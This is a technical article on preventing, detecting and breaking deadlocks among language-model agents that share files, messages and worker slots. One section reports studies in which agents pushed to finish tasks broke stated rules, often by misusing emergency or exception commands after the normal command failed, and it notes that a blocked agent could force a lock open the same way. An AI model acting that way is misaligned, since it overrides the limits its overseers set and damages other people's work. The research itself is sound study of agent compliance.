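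Late claims can cause deadlock again if an agent keeps its old items while waiting for a new one. Nikolaev's software avoids this by refusing the claim instead of making the agent wait, though the agent may then be unable to finish its task. The test did not exercise this refusal, because the software granted all seven late claims. The software also stopped two runs in which an agent tried to write somewhere the planner had not listed.

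### Locks that expire

A lease removes the third condition, no preemption, because the holder loses the lock when time runs out. In *LAP* (2026), a protocol for agents that share laboratory instruments, an agent gets sole use of an instrument for a set time and must renew the lease before it expires. Any other agent that asks for the instrument receives an error with the holder's name and the expiry time, so it can queue or try again later.

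Leases limit how long a deadlock lasts, but they don't stop one from forming. If A and B have ten-minute leases when they block each other, they stay blocked until one lease expires. But if software automatically renews each agent's leases for as long as the agent is running, neither lease expires, and A and B wait forever.

Expiry also creates a problem, which Kleppmann's *How to do distributed locking* (2016) illustrates with ordinary programs. A program takes a lease and then pauses, perhaps because the system has stopped it to free up memory. The lease expires during the pause. When the program resumes, it writes to the file as if it still held the lock, while another program is using the file.

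A language-model agent can pause for a long time while working normally. *Token Coherence* (2026) proposes a default write lease of 30 seconds, after which the system treats the agent as failed and restores the last saved version. The paper reports that this can discard a valid change because the model was still generating it. Choosing a better limit would require knowing how long models take to respond, which the paper does not model.

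*Fencing tokens* prevent the late write from doing damage. The lock service attaches a number to each lease, and the number goes up each time it grants a new one:

1. A takes the lease on prices.py, receives the number 7, and begins a long stretch of reasoning.
2. The lease expires. B takes it and receives the number 8.
3. B saves its change along with its number, and the file store records that it has seen 8.
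4. A, unaware that it has lost the lease, tries to save with the number 7. The store has already seen a higher number, so it rejects the change.

The etcd project, which makes a database for coordinating groups of computers, publishes two small programs that reproduce the late write and then block it in this way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces the idea back to Chubby, a Google lock service that Burrows described in 2006.

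A gap remains between steps 2 and 3. If A's change arrives after B has read the file but before B has saved anything, the store will accept A's 7 because it has not yet received B's 8. B is then working from an out-of-date version. The store can close the gap by recording B's number when B reads, or by accepting only the number that the lock service lists as current. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adopts the second rule, under which the system must reject a replaced worker even if it is still running.

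The software that carries out an agent's tool calls can attach the fencing number, so the agent doesn't have to remember to do it. But the resource has to check the number, and an ordinary file system will accept a write from anyone with permission. Fencing can also leave a task partly done. If A's lease expires after it has renamed the function in only one file, the store will reject its changes to the others, and something has to restore the first file.

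### Letting the older agent win

A system can order the agents instead of the resources. In 1978 Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis proposed two such rules for databases, in which each task gets a timestamp when it starts. Agents launched together still need different timestamps, so Emory University's *Preventing deadlock with timestamps* uses unique ones.

Under *wait-die*, an older agent waits for a lock held by a younger one. If a younger agent requests a lock held by an older one, it "dies", meaning the system undoes its work, releases its locks and makes it start again. Under *wound-wait*, an older agent takes the lock from a younger one, and the system undoes the younger agent's work. A younger agent waits for a lock held by an older one.

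Suppose A started at 9:00 and B at 9:02. A holds prices.py and B holds orders.py.

| Event | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
|---|---|---|
| At 9:10, A asks for orders.py | A is older, so it waits for B. | A is older, so the system undoes B's work and gives A the file. |
| At 9:12, B makes its next request | B asks for prices.py. B is younger, so the system undoes its work, and A gets orders.py. | B has started again and asks for orders.py. B is younger, so it waits. |
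| A finishes | B can start again and take both files. | B gets orders.py and continues. |

Neither rule allows a cycle. Under wait-die, every arrow in the wait-for graph runs from an older agent to a younger one, so an agent in a cycle would have to be older than itself. Under wound-wait, every arrow runs the other way. To keep the arrows in one direction when several agents are waiting for the same lock, the system must pass it to the youngest waiting agent under wait-die and to the oldest under wound-wait.

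The rules differ in how often they undo work. If B restarts at 9:13 under wait-die, it asks for orders.py, which A now holds, and immediately dies again. In their slides for *Database System Concepts*, Silberschatz, Korth and Sudarshan note that a task may die several times before it gets what it needs, and that wound-wait is less prone to this. A system can also avoid most of these restarts by waiting to restart B until A has finished.

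An agent that restarts must keep its original timestamp. New arrivals are always younger, so B will eventually become the oldest agent in the system, and after that neither rule can undo its work. If B instead received a new timestamp with each restart, it could lose to older agents forever. Language-model agents could easily lose their original timestamps, because a framework that replaces a stopped agent with a fresh session may treat the replacement as a new task.

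These rules suit agents that discover their needs as they go, since an agent may ask for anything at any time. But the system must be able to undo an agent's work, often minutes of it. Version control can restore files, but it cannot unsend an email. Yang and colleagues identify such irreversible actions as a basic limit on rollback. They also point out that part of an agent's state is in its context. If the system restores orders.py but leaves B's context alone, B may carry on as if its edits were still there. Wound-wait adds another difficulty, because it may require the system to interrupt a model while it is generating a response.

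### The banker's algorithm

All these rules restrict agents even in many cases where no deadlock would have followed. Dijkstra's *banker's algorithm* instead evaluates each request separately. Before starting, each agent states the most it could need, and a central "banker" postpones any request that could lead to deadlock.

Suppose three agents share a web service that allows ten connections at a time. Each agent keeps its connections until its job is done, and may need more to finish it.

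| Agent | Slots held | Maximum need | Could still ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The agents hold eight slots, so two are free. The banker checks whether there is an order in which all three could finish even if each asked for its maximum:

1. B could ask for two more, and two are free. When it finishes, it returns all four of its slots, so four are free.
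2. A could ask for four more, and four are free. When it finishes, it returns eight, so eight are free.
3. C could ask for five more, and eight are free. It finishes too.

The state is therefore *safe*. Suppose C asks for one more slot. If the banker granted it, C would hold three and one slot would be free. A could still ask for four more, B for two and C for four. One slot is not enough to guarantee that any of them finishes, so the new state would be *unsafe*, and the banker makes C wait even though a slot is available. The banker would also make A wait if A asked for one. It can give B a slot, because B would then need at most one more, and one would be free.

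In *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm* (1982), Dijkstra proved that the banker needs to look for an order only once. Suppose it has lined up some agents that could finish but can't add another. Each remaining agent could ask for more than the free slots plus everything the lined-up agents would return. If the remaining agents all do so before giving anything back, none of them can finish, whatever the banker does, so trying another order is pointless. Dijkstra credits L. Zwanenburg with a shortcut. If the state before granting a request is safe, the banker can stop checking as soon as the requesting agent appears in the order.

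As NYU's *Operating Systems* (2008) explains, the agents in an unsafe state may all finish with luck, but the manager cannot guarantee it. If C gets its extra slot, all three agents are still running, so they are not yet deadlocked. They deadlock if each then asks for two more slots before returning any, because only one is free. But B may finish with the two slots it has, which leaves three free. If A then needs only three more instead of four, it can finish and return seven, which is enough for C.

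The banker's algorithm is therefore conservative, to a degree that depends on the stated maximums. If every agent overstates its needs, few states will count as safe and most agents will wait, while a single agent understating its needs breaks the guarantee against deadlock. Dijkstra proved that every postponed request eventually succeeds when the group of agents is fixed. If new agents keep arriving, a large request could wait forever behind small ones unless the algorithm also considers waiting time.

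### When agents cannot state their needs

The most a language-model agent will need is hard to predict. *HiveMind* (2026) estimates that a single coding session may use between 50,000 and 500,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Unlike slots, tokens cannot be returned after an agent uses them. But if the same kind of job can use ten times as much on one occasion as on another, a safe estimate will usually be much too high.

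The surrounding software can set a maximum instead. Before each model call, *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, reserves the most tokens the call could use, and afterwards counts only the tokens used. This works because the software already limits the length of a single call. The banker's algorithm needs a limit for an entire job, and software could impose that too, by refusing A a ninth slot whatever A says it needs. A would then never exceed its stated maximum, but a job that needed nine slots would fail.

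Only some of these rules have trouble when an agent discovers partway through its work which resources it needs. The banker's algorithm and all-at-once requests depend on a complete list of needs in advance. A fixed order still works if the agent can release what it holds and start again. The age rules and leases work without a forecast.

An agent that ignores its instructions can break any of these rules, for example by writing to a file without taking the lock or by continuing to work after the system signals it to stop and restart. Whether a rule holds against such an agent depends on where the rule is enforced.

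### Rules in prompts and rules in software

The simplest way to introduce a rule is to put it in the prompt. This worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the odd-even rule in *DPBench*, but the test had only 20 episodes, so the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%. Yang and colleagues think such prompts give "limited and brittle guarantees" because they depend on how well the model follows instructions.

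In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents break a rule that stops them from finishing a task. They gave 12 open-weight models office tasks in simulated organisations. Each task could be completed only by touching something the agent had to leave alone, such as a batch job that another team was running. Nobody was available to grant permission, so an agent could comply only by stopping short and reporting back. An agent that needs a file a colleague has locked is in a similar position.

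In one version, the user stated the rule in the instructions, while in another it appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. Some runs also included an instruction to see the task through and up to six automatic messages that sent the agent back to work when it stopped.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without the push | Violations with the push |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
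| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents were pushed to finish, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in their context. Violation rates under that condition ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, so the same locking rule might work well with one model and hardly at all with another. The rule is probably safer in the instructions than in a project's documentation.

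In the violations that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, agents most often used an exception command, such as one meant for emergencies, after the normal command had failed. A blocked agent could misuse a command that forces a lock open in the same way.

Agents may also lack the facts they need to follow a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's general rules to the prompt cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases, but the prompt did not include the particular facts needed to apply those rules. Similarly, an agent told not to edit files that others are using has to know which files those are, and locking software already keeps a list of them.

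Software can instead check every tool call before carrying it out. Elkoussy and Perez tested a version that blocked any call that broke the procedure and warned the agent. It raised compliance in five of their seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.60 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two models that already scored well scored slightly lower. The agents could have forced a blocked call through by repeating it, but they rarely did. A stricter version ended a run after repeated violations. Three models scored lower under it than with no enforcement, because they had no chance to recover. When the software refuses a lock request, it should probably tell the agent why and let the agent continue with something else.

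Checking calls one at a time can enforce the order in which agents take locks, but it can't ensure that they release them, a limit Elkoussy and Perez also describe. Lock order is a safety property, so software can block the first call that violates it. Releasing every lock is a liveness property, which no single call violates because an agent can still comply until the run ends. Enforcing release therefore requires a lease or some other deadline.

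Protection also depends on which rule the software enforces. *LeaseGuard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents with powerful permissions, compared several kinds of protection in scripted tests. A plain lock only made requests go through one at a time. It allowed the same destructive actions as no protection, because it did not record whether one agent was entitled to displace another. Banning destructive commands altogether protected the agents already using a resource but kept others from finishing legitimate tasks. LeaseGuard's own software checks who holds the resource, whether the holder is still healthy, and whether the newcomer has explicit authority to displace it.

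Nikolaev's guarantee covers only changes made through his system, and an agent with an ordinary command line could bypass it by writing to the files directly. A strict version therefore has to run each agent in a closed environment where the checked tools are the only way to reach shared resources.

### The rules compared

The table assumes that software enforces each rule and that agents eventually finish when they have what they need.

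| Rule | Condition removed | Information needed | Main cost | Remaining risk of starvation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of resources | Circular wait | A number for every resource | Releasing resources and repeating work after a late discovery | Yes, unless each lock has a fair queue |
| Everything at once | Hold and wait | A full list of needs before starting | Idle resources and less parallel work | Yes, for an agent that needs several popular resources |
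| Leases with fencing tokens | No preemption, once the lease expires | A time limit, and the current number for each resource | Lost work when a slow agent runs out of time | Yes, if a task always outlasts its lease |
| Wait-die | Circular wait | Each agent's original start time | Younger agents may restart several times | None, if restarted agents keep their timestamps |
| Wound-wait | Circular wait, by preemption | Each agent's original start time | Interrupting younger agents and undoing their work | None, if restarted agents keep their timestamps |
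| Banker's algorithm | Circular wait, by postponing unsafe requests | Each agent's maximum need, and what each one holds | Delaying requests that might have been harmless | Yes, if new agents keep arriving and the banker ignores waiting time |

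## Agents that wait for each other's messages or for approval

Agents can deadlock without taking any locks. Suppose A needs to know the new format of the order records, so it asks B and waits. B hasn't settled the format, because that depends on whether A's renamed function will return prices in euros or in cents. B therefore asks A and waits too, and neither will reply until the other does.

The messaging software determines whether this is a deadlock. If an agent asks a question through a tool call that returns only when the reply arrives, its model does not run while it waits. Each agent's question then stays unread in the other's mailbox. A more capable model wouldn't help, because neither model gets a turn. If the tool call returned as soon as the message was sent, A could read B's question on its next turn and answer it.

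Chandy, Misra and Haas (1983), in *Distributed Deadlock Detection*, call this a communication deadlock. They define it for processes that each wait until a message arrives from any one of certain others. A set of processes is deadlocked if:

1. every process in the set is idle;
2. every process that a member is waiting for is also in the set; and
3. no message is on its way from one member to another.

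Without the third condition, A and B would count as deadlocked if both were waiting while B's answer was already on its way. If B is stuck in an infinite loop, A will wait forever. But no general method can tell an infinite loop from a long computation, so Chandy and colleagues don't count A as deadlocked while B is still running.

### Waiting for every reply or for any one

An agent that has asked several others may need all their replies, or it may be able to continue after any one of them. Knapp (1987), in *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases*, calls these AND and OR requests. They make no difference when each agent waits for only one other, as A and B do, but they do in larger groups. Suppose there are four agents:

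| Agent | Waiting for |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | C and D, or either of them |
| C | A |
| D | Nobody. It is working on its reply to B. |

The arrows from A to B, B to C and C to A form a cycle. If B needs replies from both C and D, then A, B and C are deadlocked. D will reply, but B will still need C's reply, which depends on A, which depends on B.

If B needs only one reply, D's is enough. B continues and answers A, and then A answers C. The cycle is harmless because a path of arrows leads out of it to an agent that is still working.

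Now suppose that D, before replying, asks A a question and waits. Every path of arrows then leads back into the group, so no agent is free to send the reply that would release another. The group forms a *knot*. An agent is in a knot if every agent that can be reached from it by following arrows can also reach it. When any one reply is enough to free an agent, a knot of waiting agents is deadlocked, provided no reply is already on its way.

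Agents outside the knot can also be stuck. An orchestrator waiting only for A isn't part of the knot, because no arrow leads back to it, but it will still wait forever. Under Knapp's full test, a waiting agent is deadlocked if it is in a knot or can reach only deadlocked agents.

Some waits fall between the two kinds, such as a change that needs approval from any two of three reviewers. Such a rule can always be written with "and" and "or", in this case as "X and Y, or X and Z, or Y and Z". But the list grows quickly, and a rule requiring five approvals out of ten would need 252 combinations. Knapp knows of no familiar graph pattern that marks deadlock when "and" and "or" are mixed.

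A language-model agent may have no definite rule for which replies it needs before it proceeds. For example, it may plan to ask agents C and D and go ahead "once I have enough". Monitoring software can record which agents were asked, but not which replies would be enough.

### Delegation and the ways cycles return

Strict delegation prevents cycles of requests by applying the fixed-order rule to agents instead of files. An agent may wait only for subagents it has created, and subagents may not ask it anything in return. Every arrow then runs one level down the tree, so no path of arrows can return to its starting point. The agents at the bottom wait for nobody, and when they finish, those above them can continue.

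Few real systems are this strict. If a subagent finds its instructions unclear and asks its parent, which is already waiting for the subagent's result, the two form a cycle in which each waits for the other. Messages between agents on the same level, which Anthropic's agent teams send through a mailbox, can create longer cycles.

People can be part of a cycle too. Suppose a reviewer handles requests in the order they arrive. Agent A's request is first, but the reviewer won't approve it without agent B's test results. B can't run the tests until the reviewer approves its access to the test database, and that request is further back in the queue. The reviewer and B are waiting for each other, and A is waiting for the reviewer. A reviewer who notices this can handle B's request first, but software that shows only one request at a time would hide the problem.

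### When waiting agents hold every worker slot

Even strict delegation can jam if there is a limit on how many agents run at once. Suppose a system has four worker slots:

1. Four lead agents start and take all four slots.
2. Each lead creates a subagent to write tests, then waits for the result without giving up its slot.
3. The four subagents queue for a slot, and none becomes free.

Each of the four leads is waiting for its own subagent, and each subagent is waiting for any one of the leads to finish and free a slot. The requests alone form a set of trees, but the waits for slots add arrows from each subagent back to all four leads. The eight agents therefore form a knot, so none of them can proceed.

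A subagent could use any slot, so a cycle alone would not jam the system. If the fourth lead had done its own testing, it would have finished and freed its slot. A subagent could then have run in that slot, allowing its lead to finish, and so on through the queue. A system like this can therefore work well with three jobs at a time and stop completely when a fourth arrives.

The jam cannot happen if the number of agents that can be waiting for subagents at once is smaller than the number of slots, because at least one slot is always available to an agent that can work. With one layer of subagents, four slots can safely support three leads. If three leads each have a deputy that also delegates, six agents may be waiting at once, so the system needs at least seven slots to rule out a jam. Language-model agents often decide when to delegate, so the software has to enforce the limit.

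Another solution is to free a lead's slot while it waits for a subagent's result. The software can save the lead's context and resume the lead when the result arrives, though the lead may still hold locks on files while it waits. A subagent can also run in its parent's slot, which is safe, but a parent's subagents then have to run one after another.

### Waking the agent that receives a question

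*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a way for agents to ask each other questions freely without deadlock. It is part of SPELL, a programming language in which a model writes the program that determines what happens on its next turn. After sending a message, a SPELL agent can either carry on or sleep until a reply arrives.

O'Connor's argument uses a graph with an arrow from each sleeping agent to each agent whose response it is waiting for. Only three kinds of change can occur:

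1. A new agent appears, either awake or asleep.
2. An awake agent asks one or more others a question and goes to sleep. New arrows run from it to them, and they all wake up. If any of them was itself waiting for a response, its own arrows disappear.
3. An awake agent goes to sleep, for example because it has finished. Every arrow pointing to it disappears, and any agent that has lost its last arrow wakes up.

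When A asks B for the record format, an arrow runs from A to B. When B asks A about the price unit, an arrow runs from B to A, but the message wakes A, and A's own arrow disappears. A replies and goes back to sleep until B's next message, and B then sends the format. If both ask at the same moment, both end up awake.

O'Connor defines deadlock as a state in which every agent is asleep and at least one arrow remains, and claims that no state without deadlock can lead to one with it. Taken literally, that claim isn't quite true. If A and B were somehow asleep and waiting for each other while C was working, the state would not count as deadlock, because C is awake, but it would become deadlock as soon as C finished.

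If the graph starts without cycles, as SPELL's does with its single main agent, the permitted changes never create one. A new cycle would have to use a new arrow, but new arrows lead only to agents that are awake and have no arrows of their own, so the path stops there. Any agent that others are waiting for is either awake or waiting for someone else, because an agent that goes to sleep without waiting for anyone loses the arrows pointing to it. Following the arrows from any waiting agent therefore always leads to one that is awake. This also rules out a deadlock among some of the agents while others keep working, which O'Connor's definition does not cover.

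The drawback is that an agent may wake without what it asked for. When B's question wakes A, the graph no longer records that A was waiting. If A had been waiting for three subagents, its model has to keep track of this and resume the wait. An agent also wakes if the one it asked finishes without replying. According to SPELL's instructions, this can look like a message with an empty body. Each extra awakening requires another call to the model. Two agents could also keep waking each other with questions forever, which would be livelock.

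The guarantee covers only waits that go through this mechanism, so background computations that agents start can still wait for one another forever. The software must also prevent two simultaneous changes from interfering with each other, and O'Connor writes only that version 0.1.0 "appears to accomplish this". Version 0.4.0 revamped the protocol.

Experiments with SPELL have focused more on whether models can use such commands than on whether the commands prevent deadlock. On coding benchmarks, O'Connor saw only two attempts to delegate to other agents, both probably harmful. In games that required agents to run separately and exchange messages, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22 of 24.

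### One script for all the agents

Engineers can also settle the order of messages before the agents start. A *choreography* is a single script that lists every message with its sender and receiver. Software then derives each participant's program from the script, a step called *projection*. A script for A and B might be:

1. A asks B for the record format.
2. B asks A for the price unit.
3. A sends B the price unit.
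4. B sends A the record format.

A is programmed to send a request, wait for a question, send the unit and wait for the format. B is programmed to wait for the request, send the question, wait for the unit and send the format. They can't deadlock, because the sender of the earliest message that hasn't arrived has already received everything it needed from earlier steps in the script. It can therefore send that message, if it hasn't already.

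Scripts with choices need more care. *Mech* (2026) gives the example of a shop that decides whether a customer should pay, receive a refund or do neither. If the shop chooses neither, there is no invoice, and a customer who doesn't know about the decision could wait for one forever. The script therefore needs a message telling the customer what the shop chose. According to Acclavio, Manara and colleagues (2026) in *Choreographic Programming*, a cornerstone of the field is the theorem that every choreography can be projected to programs that correctly carry it out. They describe proofs of this theorem as notoriously difficult and offer a simpler one.

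*Multiparty session types* apply the same idea to programs that people write separately. A session type describes one side of a conversation, such as "send an integer, receive a boolean, end" (*Concordat*, 2026). Each participant's type comes from one global protocol, and a checker tests whether the participant's program follows that type. In *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026), projection, the step that derives these types, is a partial function, so it gives no result for some global protocols. This usually happens because a participant would have to behave differently after a choice without knowing what was chosen.

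As with locks, freedom from deadlock does not rule out starvation. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026) also defines a stronger liveness property. It assumes fair scheduling, under which a message that keeps being possible eventually goes through.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) adapts the method to language-model agents. One agent makes each decision and broadcasts the result to the others, so projection always works. The projected programs control the order of messages, and the models do the work between messages. The guarantee against deadlock holds even for workflows the system generates while running. According to the paper, practical frameworks such as LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI don't appear to offer this guarantee.

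All these guarantees concern the order and form of messages, so a free-form message can satisfy them without serving its purpose. Suppose step 4 of the script calls for B to send the record format as text, and B writes, "Which countries does the shop sell to?" The software accepts this text as the record format. A then either treats the question as a format or recognises it as a question but has no step in the script for answering it. The agents avoid deadlock, but the result is wrong or the task fails. The script could allow any number of further questions, but then it would no longer ensure that the conversation ends.

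Choices raise a similar difficulty, because the software has to turn a model's text into one of the script's options. *Concordat* lists several tools that force a model's output to fit a given grammar. They can ensure that the model names a permitted option, but not that it's the right one. The guarantee also assumes that every model call eventually returns and that agents don't wait for anything outside the script, such as a locked file or a person.

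### What MCP and A2A provide

Two widely used standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), address some of these waits. MCP connects an agent's software, the *client*, to *servers* that offer tools and data. A2A lets agents give tasks to other agents. Both specifications use "must" for obligations, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options.

MCP used to allow the same pattern of questions that left A and B stuck. A server could send the client a question while handling the client's request. The original request stayed active until the client responded (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). A client that couldn't handle a question while waiting for its own result would have deadlocked with the server.

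The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed this pattern. Under its *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a server that needs something from the client must return its question as the result of the call. The client then repeats the original request with the answer attached. As in SPELL, receiving the question ends the client's wait.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that the sender of a request set a timeout, then cancel the request and stop waiting if no reply arrives in time. A client may restart the timeout whenever the server reports progress, but should still enforce a maximum wait, because a server that kept reporting progress could otherwise keep the client waiting indefinitely. These are only recommendations, so a client with no timeout can comply with the specification and still wait forever.

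Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines an extension that longer jobs can use. The server returns a task number, and the client periodically checks the task's status. If the server needs information, the status changes to "input_required" and the client receives the questions. If the client answers only some of them, the task may stay in that state until the client has answered them all. A task can have a time limit, but the server may set it to unlimited. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but need not carry it out, so a client that cancels a task to free a file can't assume that the file is free.

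Checking a task's status periodically does not by itself prevent deadlock. If agents A and B each give the other a task, and neither will finish the task it received until it gets the other's result, both tasks can stay at "working" forever. But the agents' software is not blocked while they wait, so it can still detect the problem, answer a question or give up.

A2A also has a state for tasks that need input. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page on tasks calls it "interrupted" rather than a final state such as completed, failed or cancelled, so someone still has to answer or cancel the task. *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows*, a technical blog post, calls it "a stuck workflow" when an approval has waited three days and nobody has escalated it. The post advises teams to decide in advance who may cancel a task. The client that created the task usually can, and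 an agent further up the chain may be able to if the protocol and local policy allow it.

A2A makes waiting cycles between organisations hard to see because it treats the other agent as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, a client gets a description of the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's memory or plan. Agent A can therefore see that agent B is working on A's task, but not that B is waiting for A. To find the cycle, someone would have to combine the task records from both sides.

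## Finding a deadlock and breaking it

Where no rule prevents deadlock, the software around the agents can let deadlocks happen, then find and break them. A simple way to find them is to have a central monitor keep the wait-for graph. When an agent starts waiting for a lock or a reply, the software that handles the request reports the wait to the monitor, which adds an arrow to the graph and removes it when the wait ends.

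A cycle can form only when the monitor adds an arrow, so each time it adds one from A to B, it follows the arrows that lead on from B. If a path returns to A, the agents on that path are deadlocked, provided that each resource has one copy and each agent needs everything it is waiting for.

Knapp notes that detection stops if a central monitor fails, and that traffic to and from the monitor can slow the whole system. He adds that over 90% of cycles in typical database applications involve only two parties, so finding most of them doesn't require a view of the whole system. Both drawbacks matter less for twenty agents on one project, whose reports are few compared with their model calls. But a central monitor needs reports from every agent, and separate organisations may not want to share theirs.

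### Deadlocks that never happened

Reports take time to arrive, so the monitor's graph can show a cycle that never existed. Suppose A has locked prices.py on one machine and B has locked orders.py on another.

| Time | What happens | Monitor's graph |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A asks for orders.py. The report arrives at once. | A → B |
| 10:00:05 | B releases orders.py, and A gets it. The network delays the report. | A → B |
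| 10:00:06 | B asks for prices.py. The report arrives at once. | A → B, B → A |
| 10:00:09 | The delayed report arrives. | B → A |

For three seconds the graph shows a deadlock, although A has both files and is working. This is a *phantom deadlock*. If the monitor responds by stopping A, A loses its work unnecessarily. Lecture slides by Krzyzanowski (2023) give a similar example with three processes.

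B caused the confusion by releasing one lock and then asking for another. *Two-phase locking*, a common rule in databases, forbids a task from acquiring any lock after it has released one. Knapp cites a proof that under this rule a phantom deadlock can occur only if some task aborts spontaneously. Suppose no task aborts, and the monitor's graph shows a cycle in which some waits have already ended. Suppose also that A's wait for B was the first to end. It ended because B released a lock, so B was not waiting at that moment. B's own wait in the cycle must therefore have ended earlier or begun later. It can't have ended earlier, because A's wait was the first to end. It can't have begun later, because B would then have been asking for a lock after releasing one, which the rule forbids.

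Agents often release one file and then take another, and people cancel agents partway through. The monitor can guard against most phantom deadlocks by checking again before it acts. If every request has its own number, the monitor can check with the lock software whether each request in the cycle is still open. If they all are, they were all open when the monitor found the cycle, so the cycle was real. Someone could still cancel an agent just after the check, and Knapp notes that no method can report only genuine deadlocks if tasks may abort at any time.

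### Probes that follow the arrows

Chandy, Misra and Haas showed how to find a cycle without a central monitor. Suppose agents A, B and C each run on a separate machine. A is waiting for a file that B holds, B for one that C holds, and C for one that A holds. Each machine has a *controller*, a program that manages its locks and records what its agent is waiting for. The controllers send one another short messages called *probes*, so the method works even when none of the three models is running.

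A probe carries three names: the agent that may be deadlocked, the agent that is sending the probe, and the agent that receives it.

1. A's controller sends the probe (A, A, B) to B's controller.
2. B's controller checks that B is waiting, that it has not already recorded A as depending on B, and that B has not already granted A's request. It then records that A depends on B and sends (A, B, C).
3. C's controller makes the same checks and sends (A, C, A).
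4. A is still waiting, so its controller accepts the probe. A depends on itself and is therefore deadlocked.

If C had been working, its controller would have discarded the probe. A probe sent before the cycle is complete also disappears, so each controller should send one when its agent starts waiting. The controller of the last agent to start waiting will then find the cycle.

This search took three messages. In general, a search takes at most one probe for each ordered pair of agents that communicate, so N agents need at most N × (N − 1) probes, or 380 for 20 agents. If each of those 20 agents waits for only one other, 20 probes are enough. Chandy and colleagues suggest sending probes only after an agent has waited for some minimum time, because most waits end on their own.

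An agent outside the cycle may also be stuck. If an orchestrator is waiting for A, its probe passes through A, B and C and returns to A. A's controller then drops the probe because it has already recorded that the orchestrator depends on A. The orchestrator learns of the deadlock only if A's controller reports it.

When any one of several agents could free a waiting agent, a returning probe does not prove a deadlock, since another path may lead to an agent that is still working. For this case, Chandy and colleagues use queries and replies. A waiting agent's software sends a query to every agent that could free it. A recipient that is also waiting passes the query on to every agent that could free it in turn, and replies only after all of those queries have been answered. If the same query reaches it again by another path, it replies at once. A working agent does not reply. If the agent that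 started the search receives replies to all its queries, it is deadlocked, because every agent that could have helped is also waiting.

Algorithms like these are easy to get wrong. In *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection*, Rowicki, Francalanza and Scalas (2025) found an error in a version they tried. Suppose A is waiting for an answer from B, and B is waiting for one from C. B's monitor sends a probe to C. Before the probe arrives, C answers B and then asks A a question. C is now waiting, so its monitor passes the probe to A, and A's monitor passes it to B. If C's answer has not yet reached B, B's monitor reports a deadlock that doesn't exist.

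Rowicki and colleagues think the 1983 algorithm avoids this only through an unstated assumption. But the algorithm's third check seems to catch the case, because C's controller would know that C had already answered B. Rowicki and colleagues solved the problem by reversing the probes, so that each monitor sends them to the services waiting for its own service. They proved that this version reports every deadlock and no false ones, and checked the proof by computer.

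The tool DDMon places a monitor beside each service to observe only the messages going in and out. The same design might suit language-model agents because it does not depend on how the model works. However, the proof assumes that each service handles one request at a time and eventually answers if it gets the replies it needs, so it does not cover an agent that fails to answer.

In tests with up to 11,000 services, forwarding all messages through monitors tripled the number of messages. Waiting five seconds before sending probes removed nearly all the probe traffic in normal operation, but a deadlock that began at about 3 seconds was not reported until 8 seconds. That delay would hardly matter to agents whose steps take minutes.

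### Timeouts

Many systems end any wait that exceeds a time limit instead of looking for cycles. This also works when the other agent has crashed. But the length of a wait doesn't show whether the other agent is slow or stuck. A five-minute limit would end B's harmless wait for A's eight-minute change, and a twenty-minute limit would let a real deadlock last twenty minutes. To choose a limit that avoids both problems, someone has to know how long a legitimate wait can last.

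Rowicki and colleagues point out that timeouts can also hide a deadlock, because people may mistake the failed requests for temporary slowness. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes a program that kept timing out because it held a lock its own next step needed. The coding agent Claude Code, running mostly on a DeepSeek model, tried to fix it by releasing the lock sooner. Twelve more failures then appeared in the logs within six minutes, and only the third fix worked.

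A time limit is more useful for deciding when to look for a deadlock. After five minutes, B's software can send a probe. If the probe returns, B is deadlocked. If it doesn't, B can go on waiting, up to a much longer limit that covers crashes.

### Agreement when an agent may have crashed

If an agent has been silent for an hour, the others may need to agree whether to give its task to someone else. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one process may crash and there is no limit on how long steps and messages take. The proof assumes that processes have no clocks and that every message eventually arrives. It also requires that all processes that decide choose the same answer, and that both "yes" and "no" are possible outcomes.

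The proof shows how unlucky timing can postpone the decision forever:

1. In at least one starting position, both outcomes are still possible. If every starting position had a fixed outcome, there would be two positions that differed only in one agent's vote but led to opposite outcomes. If that agent crashed before doing anything, the others could not tell the two positions apart, so they could not reach opposite outcomes.
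2. While both outcomes are possible, any message on its way can be delivered, perhaps after some others, so that both remain possible. Otherwise there would be a point at which the outcome depended entirely on what one agent did next. If that agent fell silent, the others would have to decide without knowing what it had done.
3. Repeating the second step delivers every message, yet nobody ever decides. No agent has to crash in this run. The possibility of a crash is enough, because it prevents the others from simply waiting for the silent agent.

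The theorem proves only that some run never reaches agreement, not that agreement usually fails. It does not apply where delays have a known limit, and Fischer and colleagues note that solutions exist for that case. Clocks alone don't help if a message can take any length of time. Protocols such as Raft, which etcd uses, never produce two different decisions, and they reach a decision once messages arrive promptly enough.

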